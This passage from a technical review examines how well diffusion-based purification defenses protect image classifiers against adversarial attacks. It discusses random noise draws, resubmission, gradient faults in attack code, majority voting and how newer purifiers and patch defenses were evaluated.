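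The remaining accuracy also depends heavily on the perturbation limit. When *Shared Vulnerabilities* raised the limit from 4/255 to 8/255, the attack's success rate against DiffPure rose from 63.6% to 97.8%, and at 16/255 it reached 100%.

The three re-evaluations also scored each attacked image on a single random run of the defense. They repeated their experiments three or five times, which makes the average more precise but doesn't show how often any one image fails. A robust accuracy of 46% could mean that the defense always classifies 46% of the images correctly and always fails on the rest, or that every image has a 46% chance of being classified correctly on each run. Resubmitting an image gains the attacker nothing in the first case, but in the second, five attempts would fool the classifier at least once on about 98% of the images.

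## How much protection does the randomness give?

Much of the accuracy that purification keeps under attack depends on the attacker not knowing the defense's random draws. In one experiment with a purifier similar to DiffPure, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 47% to 17% once the attacker knew every draw. But randomness also helps attackers who can retry, because the next run may classify the same image differently. When attackers could submit each image ten times, DiffPure classified only about 23% of the images correctly every time.

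### What an attacker gains by knowing the draws

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, gave attackers the exact noise the defense would use. They followed DiffPure's procedure with the stepwise diffusion model of Ho and colleagues, which draws noise once to add to the image (the forward process) and again at each denoising step (the reverse process). They used PGD with exact gradients, a perturbation limit of 8/255, 20 iterations and 10 EOT samples.

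| Draws the attacker knew | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27 |
| Forward process | 45.41 |
| Reverse process | 35.25 |
| Both | 16.80 |

The defense lost 1.9 points when the attacker knew the forward noise, 12.0 when the attacker knew the reverse noise, and 30.5 when the attacker knew both, which is more than twice the sum of the separate losses. Either source of noise alone can make the purified image unpredictable. An attacker who knows only the forward noise can compute the noised image exactly, but the denoising steps still produce a different picture on each run, and one perturbation has to work on all of them. When the attacker knows both, the defense becomes a single fixed function, and ordinary gradient steps work well against it. The reverse noise may matter more because much of it enters late in the chain, when few denoising steps are left to remove it.

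In a second version, which used DDIM, the forward noise was the only random element. Robust accuracy was 42.19% when the attacker didn't know that noise and collapsed when the attacker did. If the noise protected the classifier mainly by drowning out the perturbation, as Nie and colleagues' first theorem suggests, knowing it should not have helped the attacker so much.

An earlier experiment suggested otherwise. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that DiffPure kept 67% robust accuracy with the same noise on every run, compared with 88% with fresh noise. They concluded that most of its robustness comes from the denoising. But they used the attack code published with DiffPure, and 88% is about twice the robust accuracy that remains when attacks use exact gradients, so their attack was probably too weak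 to fully exploit the fixed noise. They also describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random element, but the defense adds noise during denoising too, so their fixed version may still have been partly random.

That attack weakened even when the defense only alternated between two noise patterns. Accuracy rose to 83%, and with three patterns it matched the fully random version. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with 128 sets of noise, all known to the attacker. A step along the average of the 128 gradients raised the classifier's loss much less than a step aimed at one known set. They take this as evidence that no single perturbation direction works for every set. The test shows only that the average gradient is a poor way to find such a direction, since a perturbation that works for many sets could exist without the average pointing to it.

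### Why purified images move away from the originals

Liu and Wei (2025) found in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that purification moves an attacked image further from the clean original. On CIFAR-10, the Euclidean distance to the original was 1.08 after the attack and 3.64 after purification. The largest change in any colour value grew from 0.031 to 0.316 on a scale from 0 to 1, and structural similarity (SSIM) fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The distance also grew with DDIM, on ImageNet, and when they replaced the attack with random noise. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also concludes that purification rarely works by reversing a perturbation. These findings do not contradict Nie and colleagues' second theorem, whose upper bound on the distance grows with the noise level.

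The random draws cause most of the movement in the output. When Liu and Wei purified one clean image many times with different noise, the results lay about 3.28 from their centre. When they fixed the noise and varied the image slightly, within a radius of 1.00, the results lay only 0.24 from their centre. Changing the draws produced about 170 times as much variance as changing the input. The draws determine roughly where the output will land, and the denoising pulls nearby images, attacked or clean, towards that point.

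They measure this pull by the compression rate,

CR = ‖f_ξ(x + η) − f_ξ(x)‖ / ‖η‖

Here ξ is one complete set of draws, f_ξ is the purifier with those draws, and η is a small perturbation. At a CR of 0.231, the purifier reduces a perturbation of 8/255 to the strength of one slightly under 2/255 before it reaches the classifier. The table shows average compression rates for random perturbations, and robust accuracy in percent when the attacker knows all the draws.

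| Noise level t* | CR, fresh noise at each step | Robust accuracy | CR, DDIM | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.552 | 0.1 | 0.641 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.299 | 8.6 | 0.364 | 2.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.231 | 23.7 | 0.281 | 10.9 |
| 0.15 | 0.201 | 35.3 | 0.241 | 15.6 |

Stronger compression goes with higher accuracy, closely enough that accuracy can be predicted from compression. Liu and Wei measured how large a perturbation makes the classifier fail, then counted the images that would survive a perturbation of the compressed size. At a noise level of 0.10, they predicted 26.0% accuracy for the version with fresh noise and 10.6% for DDIM, close to the measured values. For a third version, which skips the forward noise, they predicted 40.9% and measured 34.9%. Overestimates make sense because an attacker can look for the directions in which perturbations shrink least. According to Liu and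 Wei's analysis, these are the directions in which natural images vary.

The purifier that scored 23.7% kept 59.3% accuracy under PGD with EOT when the attacker didn't know the draws. Liu and Wei call the accuracy under known draws genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking, meaning that the randomness hides the useful gradient. That is too harsh if the attacker can't learn the draws. An attacker who must choose a perturbation before the defense draws its noise can never do better than one who can choose it afterwards. The purifier's true accuracy against a single attempt therefore lies between its scores under the best possible attacks of each kind. For the purifier of Liu and colleagues, the current estimates are 17% with known draws and 41% with unknown draws, the latter from a longer attack with 200 iterations and 20 EOT samples. Stronger attacks could lower both figures.

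Adding more randomness makes the defense slightly more robust but less accurate on clean images. Liu and colleagues added an extra random correction to DiffPure's denoising, which raised robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% under their shorter attack but lowered clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%.

### When averaged gradients cancel

Liu and Wei point out that an attacker who uses EOT prepares a perturbation for the average of many runs, while the defense processes the image in a single run. In their tests, perturbations made for two different sets of random draws had a correlation of only 0.08. Perturbations made with EOT had a correlation of 0.17 with the best perturbation for the actual draws. Averaging more runs would bring limited gains. If every pair of runs were equally similar, this correlation would level off at √0.08, or about 0.29.

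Averaging gradients across runs can weaken an attack. Suppose brightening a certain pixel would fool half of the runs and darkening it would fool the other half. The two gradients cancel, so the attacker leaves the pixel alone, even though either change would have worked half the time. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for two groups of runs whose loss functions each have a single peak. If the peaks are far enough apart, attacking the average is less effective than attacking only one group.

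They suspect that such splits arise because one class can contain several clusters of images. To make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog, an attacker might push the image towards one of several breeds, and different noise may favour different breeds. They demonstrate the effect in a two-dimensional toy example but acknowledge they don't fully understand its causes in real images.

Their attack, DiffHammer, looks for the largest group of runs that a single perturbation can fool. At each iteration it runs the defense ten times and records, for run i, the classifier's loss L_i and its gradient g_i with respect to the purified image. These gradients are cheap because they stop before the diffusion model. DiffHammer then searches for one change d to the purified images that would fool as many runs as possible, estimating the new loss in each run as L_i + dᵀg_i. This search requires no network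 calls. Each run receives the weight

q_i = σ(L_i + dᵀg_i)

where σ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. Runs that share the weakness get high weights, and the others have little influence on the next step.

The attacker still has to carry the gradients back through the purifier. If J_i is the purifier's Jacobian in run i, the exact weighted gradient is Σ q_i J_iᵀ g_i, which takes ten backward passes through the diffusion model. Gradient grafting replaces it with

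Ĵᵀ · Σ q_i g_i

where Ĵ comes from one representative run. DiffHammer picks the run whose own attack direction seems likely to fool the most others. This needs only one backward pass through the purifier, although the attacker must still run the defense forward ten times.

Wang and colleagues report that using all ten backward passes against DiffPure lowered accuracy by only another 3.5 points and took about ten times as long. Leaving out the purifier's gradient, as BPDA does, raised accuracy by 27.4 points.

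They tested three purifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 images with WideResNet-70-16 and a limit of 8/255. The purifiers were DiffPure, GDMP and LM, which adjusts the image by gradient steps until the diffusion model predicts added noise more accurately. They ran the defense ten times on each attacked image. In the table, "average" is the accuracy over all runs, and "all ten" is the share of images that the defense classified correctly every time, both in percent.

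| Attack | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, all ten | GDMP, average | GDMP, all ten | LM, average | LM, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98 | 76.56 | 93.26 | 83.79 | 87.77 | 74.61 |
| BPDA | 70.74 | 36.72 | 80.57 | 51.95 | 55.27 | 27.54 |
| PGD | 52.73 | 31.05 | 49.41 | 36.91 | 17.99 | 9.38 |
| DiffHammer | 42.54 | 22.66 | 41.64 | 27.54 | 16.15 | 8.01 |

DiffHammer lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by 10 points more than PGD did, GDMP's by 8 more and LM's by 2 more. But its advantage over *ADBM*'s longer PGD attack on the same classifier is only about 3 points. Its speed is more impressive, since it needed only 20 iterations to come within 10% of the best result against DiffPure.

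The gap was larger on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. With a limit of 4/255, DiffPure had 54.3% average accuracy under PGD and 38.4% under DiffHammer. Conflicting gradients may matter more for larger images, though this test used only 256 photographs.

### Submitting the same image again

Lucas and colleagues named the risk from resubmission the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If an attacked image has a probability p of fooling the defense on each run, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

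1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a p = 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. At 1% per run it is 10%, and at 30% it is 97%. The attacker needs no further gradients and only has to see whether each attempt worked. A deterministic defense returns the same output for the same image, so resubmitting it gains nothing.

The formula applies to each image separately, because some images are much easier to attack than others. If every image had the same 42.54% chance of surviving a run of DiffPure under DiffHammer, only about 0.02% would survive all ten runs. In fact, 22.66% did. For another 46.3% of the images, the attack succeeded on some runs and failed on others, which leaves about 31% on which it succeeded every time. The 42.54% robust accuracy therefore combines images that DiffPure nearly always classifies correctly with images whose outcome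 varies from run to run. DiffPure classified those mixed images correctly about 43% of the time.

Wang and colleagues report that scoring each image on one run overstated DiffPure's ten-try robustness by 17.9 points. But they give 41.7% as the single-run estimate and 59.6% as the true value, which would make the estimate too low. Swapping the two figures wouldn't fix this, because they measured ten-try robustness at 22.66%. The 41.7% is probably right, since it is close to the measured average of 42.54%. Subtracting 17.9 from it gives 23.8%, which is close to the measured ten-try result, so it looks like they got 59.6% by adding the difference instead of subtracting it.

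Someone who wants any wrong answer may get one by submitting an unaltered photograph several times. DiffPure classified 91% of clean images correctly on an average run, but misclassified 23% of them at least once in ten runs.

A deterministic, adversarially trained classifier doesn't have this weakness. One such classifier had 60.0% robust accuracy by itself, however often the attacker tried. With DiffPure in front of it, average accuracy fell to between 52% and 54%, depending on the attack, and only 35% to 36% of the images were classified correctly in all ten runs.

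### Scoring a defense over several runs

To estimate what an attacker can achieve with M tries, an evaluator should run the defense at least M times on each image. Wang and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimate exists with fewer runs. With N runs, of which n went wrong, the best unbiased estimate of the chance of surviving M tries is

C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This equals the chance that M runs picked at random from the N contain no failure. If two of ten runs failed, for example, the estimated chance of surviving five tries is 10/45, or 22%. Calculating 0.8⁵ from the observed success rate would give 33%.

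Counting a single lucky success can also weaken an attack. The randomized version of AutoAttack accepted a perturbation as soon as it fooled the defense once, even if that perturbation would usually fail. Liu and colleagues changed the code to test each candidate 20 times and keep the most effective one. DiffPure's robust accuracy then fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, which helps explain why AutoAttack had seemed weak against purification.

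Randomness can also make a defense look weaker than it is if the evaluator counts an attack's lucky success in the final score. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* warns against reporting an attack as successful based on the first run in which the defense fails. When the researchers repeated DiffAttack and scored the saved images on a fresh run, DiffPure's accuracy was 55.49%, well above the published 46.88%. The broader finding still holds, since their own full-gradient attack left DiffPure with 45.69% accuracy on a fresh run.

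They also tested a defense that averages the classifier's outputs over 50 runs. Averaging raised DiffPure's accuracy under BPDA from 80.39% to 86.08%, but lowered it under the full-gradient attack from 45.69% to 42.75%. Like majority voting, averaging favors the result that most runs give, so it corrects occasional mistakes but lowers accuracy on images that most runs get wrong.

### When a printed patch gets several tries

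A random defense normally draws new noise for each frame, so a printed patch in front of a camera has a new chance to succeed every time the system processes a frame. Ten frames take about three seconds at DISPATCH's speed of 0.32 seconds per image, and about 25 seconds at DiffPAD's 2.45. If the patch has a 10% chance of succeeding on each frame, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten frames.

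Whether an attacker needs to succeed only once depends on the system. A door that opens as soon as a face-recognition system accepts someone is vulnerable to repeated attempts unless it limits them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that allows five tries. An alarm that reacts to any single detection has the same problem if the attacker wants the detector to report an object that isn't there.

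When someone tries to hide from a surveillance camera, the extra frames help the defender. A patch that hides a person in 90% of frames has only a 35% chance of hiding them in ten frames in a row, if the outcomes are independent. A single failure may be enough to raise an alarm.

Many systems combine several frames before acting. If a system takes the majority answer from five frames, a patch that succeeds on each frame 10% of the time makes the majority answer wrong less than 1% of the time, but one that succeeds 60% of the time makes it wrong 68% of the time. Like pooling 50 runs on a single image, pooling frames protects against occasional errors but not against a patch that usually works.

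These calculations assume that the defense fails independently on each frame. Even if the noise is independent, successive frames share the same patch and nearly the same angle and lighting. If the patch works from that angle for every draw of the noise, or for none, waiting for more frames makes little difference until someone moves. The physical tests of DIFFender and DISPATCH report the share of frames in which the attack succeeded, which doesn't show how those frames were grouped in time.

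If the defense reused one secret set of random draws, an attacker would gain nothing by resubmitting an identical file. This would help less with a camera, whose frames are never quite identical, although fixed draws should make the results vary less from frame to frame. Attackers would also have a reason to steal the draws, because the purifiers lost a lot of accuracy to attackers who knew every draw.

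## What is left of purification once gradients and randomness are both handled?

DiffPure keeps little of its robustness against an attacker who has accurate gradients and several tries. Kassis and colleagues, who released the DiffBreak toolkit, lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17% in a test that counted an attack as successful if any of ten purified copies of the image fooled the classifier. Taking a majority vote over the copies raised accuracy to between 39% and 48%. A second attack, which makes smooth changes with no fixed limit on how much a pixel can change, then reduced it to about 3%. Some newer purifiers score much higher, but their developers tested them less thoroughly.

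### What the theorem proves

The theoretical case for purification assumes a perfect diffusion model. If such a model purifies an input x, the probability of getting the image x̂ is proportional to

p(x̂) · exp( −ᾱ · ‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ)) )

Here p(x̂) is the density of natural images at x̂, and √ᾱ is the image's weight after noising. The output should therefore look natural and stay close to the input, which makes an adversarial output unlikely. Kassis and colleagues object that a real denoiser is a neural network that makes errors, and that an attacker can manipulate it through its input.

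Their theorem states that an attack steers the denoiser in this way whenever it backpropagates correctly through the whole purifier. Let Q(x) be the probability that the classifier mislabels the purified image. It is an integral over all the paths that the denoising could take:

Q(x) = ∫ Pr(wrong label | x̂_0) · p(path | x) d(path)

Here x̂_0 is the image at the end of a path. Only the second factor depends on x, so the attacker raises Q by making the paths that end in a misclassified image more likely. The attack does not change the network's weights, although they are described as "adversarially aligned" in the theorem.

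Nobody can compute these path probabilities directly. But each path is a fixed function of x and the random draws ξ, so if g(x, ξ) is the purified image,

∇Q(x) = E_ξ[ ∇_x Pr(wrong label | g(x, ξ)) ]

EOT estimates this average, so a plain EOT attack with correct gradients already moves the image in the direction that makes failure more likely.

The argument is sound if the functions are smooth, but it applies equally to any randomized, differentiable preprocessing, including a defense that only adds noise and blurs the picture. It gives the direction in which an attacker should move, but not how much damage the attacker can do within the perturbation limit. The second formula also contains the classifier's gradient, so the argument doesn't establish Kassis and colleagues' claim that the attack targets the denoiser "rather than the classifier". The evidence that purification fails has to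 come from their experiments.

### Faults in earlier gradient code

Kassis and colleagues found five faults in earlier attacks on purification, most of them in code that used checkpointing. Their gradient module, DiffGrad, corrects these faults.

- Earlier attacks averaged only 10 to 20 runs per gradient. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image, the gradients kept becoming more consistent up to about 64 runs. DiffGrad processes the runs in parallel and can use 128, up to 41 times faster than one after another.
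- A common software library, torchsde, stores the time of each denoising step in a different number format from the one the checkpointing code may use. Small rounding differences accumulate, and the repeated steps call the network at slightly wrong times. At DiffPure's noise level of 0.1, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself. DiffGrad uses one format throughout.
- When the attacker repeats a step, the random noise may differ, and so may the low-level routines that the graphics processor chooses. DiffGrad replays the noise and fixes the routines, which had caused a relative error of less than 0.01%. If the attacker has saved every step's input, the noise matters only for some guided purifiers, because an ordinary step simply adds its noise and the noise drops out of the derivative.
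- Earlier code ignored the gradient through the guidance in purifiers such as GDMP, because the software discards the necessary second derivatives by default. For GDMP, leaving this part out caused an error more than a hundred times the size of the correct gradient.
- DiffHammer's code ran the defense in short steps but computed gradients for longer ones, using the images saved from the short steps. The result was a correct gradient for neither chain. With DiffHammer's own settings, the error was again about as large as the gradient.

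To check DiffGrad, Kassis and colleagues compared every recomputed image with the one from the original run and found exact matches. But they measured the faults on only one image, and they say only that earlier attacks "likely" used torchsde. They also take an error of 100% to mean that the faulty gradient is nearly at right angles to the correct one. If the two gradients have equal length, a right angle would give an error of 141%, and an error of 100% means an angle of 60 degrees, so the faulty gradient would still point partly in the correct direction.

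The corrections made little difference to DiffPure's score when each finished adversarial image was tested only once. Against the new attack, run with ten iterations and 128 EOT samples, DiffPure kept 48.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 46.88% it kept against DiffAttack. At least some of the earlier attacks must therefore have had usable gradients, though the new attack reached that level in far fewer iterations.

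Guided purifiers lost more. GDMP fell from about 24% under Lee and Kim's attack to 19.53%. MimicDiffusion dropped the most. It starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance has no useful gradient. The original paper reported about 92% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but once the attack included the guidance, a majority vote over 128 purified copies classified only 26% to 28% of the images correctly.

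### Counting any failure among several runs

In their main test, Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with exact gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and WideResNet-70-16 as the classifier. They also rebuilt DiffAttack and DiffHammer with the corrected gradients. The table again gives the percentage of images classified correctly in all ten runs, and adds the percentage for which the most common label was correct.

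| Attack | DiffPure, all ten | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, all ten | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 | 27.73 | 53.52 |
| AutoAttack, exact gradients | 17.19 | 39.45 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| DiffAttack, corrected | 15.63 | 39.45 | 3.91 | 14.45 |
| DiffHammer, corrected | 10.16 | 38.28 | 7.81 | 25.39 |

In Wang and colleagues' tests against plain PGD, DiffPure classified 31.05% of images correctly in all ten runs, and GDMP 36.91%. (Kassis and colleagues swap these two figures when they quote them.) The corrected attacks were much more successful, but part of the gain may come from the scoring. Kassis and colleagues checked ten copies of an image at each of up to 100 iterations and stopped at the first failure, so one image could face up to 1,000 runs. An attacker can run such checks locally, but a lucky random draw there doesn't carry over to the defender's system.

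In a version of the test with one copy per iteration, DiffPure scored 35.16%. That is nearly 11 points below its 45.83% in *ADBM*, which tested the same classifier under a longer attack and scored finished images. The gap suggests how much scoring finished images matters, so the 17% is probably too low to estimate how often DiffPure would withstand ten submissions of one finished image.

Kassis and colleagues' comparison with Liu and colleagues, whose modified AutoAttack left DiffPure with 56.25% robust accuracy on a smaller classifier, has a similar problem. Kassis and colleagues got 30.86%, but they counted an image as lost if any of 20 final runs misclassified it. Liu and colleagues appear to have used their 20 runs to choose the most damaging candidate, so better gradients may explain only part of the 25-point gap.

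The ImageNet results are similar. With an attack limit of 4/255 and eight copies per test, all copies were right for 12% to 21% of the images, and the majority was right for 30% to 33%. These ranges cover DiffPure with two classifiers and GDMP with one. Without an attack, the majority was right for 75% to 77%.

### Do DiffAttack's and DiffHammer's additions weaken a correct attack?

Kassis and colleagues claim that the extra terms and weights in DiffAttack and DiffHammer hinder the attack once the gradients are correct. Their own results are mixed. On DiffPure, both additions lowered the all-ten score, and DiffHammer's lowered it by 7 points, or 18 images. They attribute such differences to chance and prefer to compare majority votes, where the three attacks differed by at most three images.

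Two other comparisons support the claim better. DiffHammer left GDMP with 25.39% under the majority vote, almost 9 points more than plain AutoAttack did. On ImageNet with a DeiT-S classifier, DiffAttack left DiffPure with 42.2%, while plain AutoAttack left it with 32.8%. An attacker with good gradients seems able to do without either addition, but this is a weaker conclusion than that the additions generally make attacks worse.

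The theorem shows only that EOT gives the right gradient for the average chance of failure. An attacker who needs just one success in ten runs may do better with a different goal. DiffHammer's focus on runs with a shared weakness suits such an attacker, which may explain its advantage on the all-ten score against DiffPure.

### What a majority vote restores

A defender can keep attackers from succeeding through a lucky random draw by purifying an image K times, classifying every copy and returning the most common label. An attacker then has to fool about half or more of the copies at once. Kassis and colleagues recommend this as the standard way to use purification. DiffPure's accuracy under attack rose from 35.16% with one copy to 39.45% with ten and 47.7% with 128, and GDMP's rose from 8.59% to 16.80% and 32.8%.

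Some of this rise probably comes from stopping the attack at its first success. If each purified copy of an attacked image has a 40% chance of being misclassified, six or more of ten copies will be wrong about 17% of the time. An attack that repeats the vote at every iteration then has almost a 90% chance of getting a wrong majority within a dozen iterations, even though a new vote would usually be right. With 128 copies, any one vote has less than a 1% chance of producing a wrong majority.

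DiffPure's 47.7% with 128 copies is also close to the 46% that *ADBM* reports for a single fresh run. Voting thus removes most of what an attacker gains by retrying but, like averaging the outputs of many runs, does little for images that most runs get wrong.

On small images, purification time grows much more slowly than the number of copies. On an A100 GPU, purifying a CIFAR-10 image took 5.3 seconds with one copy, 6.5 with ten and 26.5 with 128. On ImageNet, eight copies took 25 seconds, compared with 7 for one, and used all 40 GB of the GPU's memory.

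### Smooth changes that survive the noise

Most attacks change each pixel separately, which produces fine, grainy patterns that the purifier's noise can drown out. Kassis and colleagues therefore adapted UnMarker, an earlier attack by two of them that removes watermarks from images. The attack passes the image through a chain of filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere, but these filters have separate weights for each pixel, which the attack adjusts by gradient descent. To keep edges sharp, the filters give less weight to neighbours with very different colours.

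The attack also changes the pixels directly by an amount δ before filtering. If F is the chain of filters, it minimises

ℓ(F(x + δ), y) + c · max( LPIPS(x, F(x + δ)) − 0.05, 0 )

The loss ℓ falls as the defended classifier moves away from the correct label y. LPIPS measures visual difference, much like the distance d in DIFFender's prompt tuning. The large constant c, 10⁸ on CIFAR-10 and 10⁴ on ImageNet, heavily penalizes LPIPS values above 0.05, and the attack discards any result that exceeds this limit.

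Smooth changes survive the noise for the same reason that a patch's larger shapes do. At DiffPure's noise level for CIFAR-10, the noise in a single pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly five times as large as a shift of 8/255 of the colour range. Averaging over a block of 8×8 pixels reduces the standard deviation to 0.04, which is smaller than the same shift applied to the whole block.

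Under this attack on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, most of an image's 128 purified copies were classified correctly for 2.7% and 3.1% of images with DiffPure, and for 0.0% and 0.4% with GDMP. On ImageNet, with eight copies per image, the figure was at most 0.4% for both purifiers across three classifiers. DiffPure did no better with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, at 0.8%.

These scores aren't directly comparable with those for a limit of 8/255, because LPIPS doesn't cap the change to any one pixel. Both the search method and the limit changed between the 47.7% and 3.1% results on the same classifier, and a looser limit can defeat a defense by itself. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* showed this when DiffPure failed almost completely at the higher pixel limits. Running an ordinary pixel-by-pixel attack under the same LPIPS limit would separate the two effects,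 but Kassis and colleagues don't report one. They also don't test an adversarially trained classifier without a purifier, so the results don't show whether purification is any worse than its main alternative against smooth changes.

An attack without a pixel limit is still useful to a real attacker as long as nobody notices the change. Kassis and colleagues took the value of 0.05 from earlier work that had found it imperceptible, and they print examples, but they ran no new study with human viewers. They acknowledge that if the limit were too loose, visibly altered images would count as successes. StAdv, an older attack that moves pixels around instead of recolouring them, also defeated the majority vote but visibly distorted the ImageNet photographs.

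### How the newer purifiers were tested

*TARO* later repeated the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10, reducing both a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and a one-step denoising purifier to 0.0%. Two optimization-based purifiers did far better. AAOpt kept 85.4%, and TARO-2-AA, a variant of the paper's own method, kept 90.1%. The test used 64 images, three trials and 20 EOT samples.

TARO moves the image by repeated gradient steps towards a target, which it computes from two one-step estimates of the clean image. One estimate, u_c, comes from a heavily noised copy and the other, u_f, from a lightly noised copy:

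u = u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

The heavily noised copy hides more of the attack, while the lightly noised one keeps more detail. Most tests of the basic version, TARO-2, use γ = 1.4, so the target exaggerates the detail that the first estimate lacks. TARO-2-AA adds a network trained on adversarial examples to model an attacker's perturbations.

The table compares how three recent methods were attacked by their own developers on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. Robust accuracy is in percent.

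| Defense | Attack | Gradients | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARO-2 | PGD | one-step approximation | 512 | 88.27 |
| TARO-2 | AutoAttack | full | 128 | 71.09 |
| TARO-2-AA | PGD | one-step approximation | 512 | 86.91 |
| TARO-2-AA | AutoAttack | full | 128 | 87.50 |
| NADD | PGD | full | 512 | 59.52 |
| DiffPure with sample-specific noise | PGD | surrogate chain | 512 | 48.63 |

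TARO-2 lost 17 points when AutoAttack used full gradients. AutoAttack is usually weaker than PGD against randomized purifiers, so a full-gradient PGD attack might lower the score further. TARO-2-AA lost nothing, which may mean that its second network helps or that the attack had poor gradients. TARO treats its target as a constant when computing each step. If the attack code does the same, the attacker's gradient bypasses the diffusion network, much as in identity BPDA. Removing this shortcut lowered the scores by only 1 to 2 points, but that test used the one-step approximation.

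This kind of mistake can hide a complete failure. CLIPure also purifies by optimization, and its two versions were reported to have robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0%. Both figures fell to 0.0% in *TARO* when the attack differentiated through the inner optimization.

It is unclear which gradients the low-frequency attack on TARO-2-AA used, so its 90.1% is weaker evidence than the 0.0% for DiffPure. TARO-2-AA scored 94.7% on low-frequency images made against DiffPure, but those images weren't designed to fool it. TARO-2, the version without the extra network, has no low-frequency score. It scored only 69% against perturbations limited in Euclidean size, which the paper describes as smoother and harder for it to correct. The settings of TARO-2-AA also differed between the PGD and low-frequency tests, whereas a defender has to choose them before knowing the attack.

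On CIFAR-10, *NADD* adds roughly 50 times as much noise relative to the image as DiffPure does, which leaves almost nothing of the picture. During denoising, it pulls the image towards a randomly shifted copy of the input, but stops pulling before the end. Without that early stop, robust accuracy was close to zero, because the purifier rebuilt the perturbation along with the picture. A theorem in the paper is meant to show that the result keeps a minimum distance from the input. For 38 steps, the theorem applies only when that distance is below about 0.005, whereas the experiments use 0.75, and it guarantees the distance with a probability of only about 0.5%.

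NADD's PGD test on CIFAR-10 was comparatively thorough, with full gradients, 200 iterations, 20 EOT samples and seven random seeds. The resulting score of 59.52% is therefore more credible than most scores for new purifiers, though the paper compares it with scores that others obtained using approximate gradients. On ImageNet, NADD kept 44.23% at 4/255, but that figure comes from AutoAttack alone. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored 71.09% under AutoAttack, almost 12 points more than under PGD, so the ImageNet score is probably too high as well. The developers suspect that the added noise helps by disrupting attacks that depend on the diffusion model's estimates, giving them misleading ones. If so, a score over several tries would be especially informative, but they don't report one, and they didn't try low-frequency changes.

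*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* presents SSNI, which changes only how much noise a purifier adds. SSNI estimates how far an image lies from typical clean images and adds less noise to those that are closer. This raised DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images from 89.71% to 93.29%. Accuracy under attack rose by 0.65 points, from 47.98% to 48.63%, which is about as much as it varies between runs. The attack took SSNI's choice of noise level into account, but it used a surrogate chain, and the paper reports no score for several tries. In *Shared Vulnerabilities*, images made against a stand-in purifier fooled SSNI even more often than they fooled DiffPure.

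## How hard have the patch defenses themselves been attacked?

The DIFFender, DiffPAD and DISPATCH papers all include adaptive attacks on their own defenses, but these attacks were weaker than the ones that later broke diffusion purification. None of them clearly used full gradients. Only the attack on DISPATCH explicitly tried to stop the defense from finding the patch, and it never converged. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun et al., 2025) tested DIFFender independently, but reused the attack from the DIFFender paper. The high published scores therefore mainly show that the defenses can find patches not designed to be hard to find.

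### The adaptive tests side by side

The table compares the five published tests. "Not given" means that the main text doesn't state the figure.

| | DIFFender | DIFFender, extended paper | DiffPAD | DISPATCH | DIFFender, 2025 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the attack | developers | developers | developers | developers | independent group |
| Gradient | BPDA, with a straight-through estimator for thresholds | same | BPDA with the identity | not given | copied from the developers' attack |
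| EOT samples | EOT used, number not given | EOT not mentioned | EOT not mentioned | EOT not mentioned | not given |
| Iterations | 100 | 100 | 100 | at least 5,000 | not given |
| Explicit goal of evading localization | none described | none described | none described | yes | none described |
| Random runs scored | not given | not given | average of three | average of three | not given |
| Images | 512 | 512 | 512 | 288 | not given |
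| Result | 88.3% (AdvP), 71.9% (LaVAN) | same | 90.0% (AdvP), 88.3% (LaVAN) | precision of 0.845 to 0.908 | shown only in a chart |

The two DIFFender papers report the same scores to the decimal, so they almost certainly describe one experiment, but only the paper by Kang and colleagues mentions expectation over transformation (EOT). The strongest attacks on DiffPure used 20 or more EOT samples and often ran for 200 iterations.

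Some of DIFFender's scores suggest that the adaptive AdvP attack was weak. With the Swin-S classifier, accuracy was 93.8% on clean images and 94.5% under attack, which means about four more images were classified correctly. With ResNet-50, it fell only from 83.6% to 83.2%. These results could reflect a weak attack as easily as a strong defense. LaVAN did more harm, reducing DIFFender's accuracy to 85.9% on Swin-S and 55.9% on ResNet-50, so the 71.9% on Inception-V3 isn't typical of every classifier.

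LaVAN also left the undefended ResNet-50 with 14.8% accuracy. A white-box attacker who controls 5% of the image should normally reduce accuracy further, so 100 iterations may have been too few even without a defense.

When Fu and colleagues tested DiffPAD, they ran AdvP and LaVAN for 500 iterations if the attacks ignored the defense, but for only 100 if the attacks took it into account. An adaptive attack is harder and would normally need more iterations.

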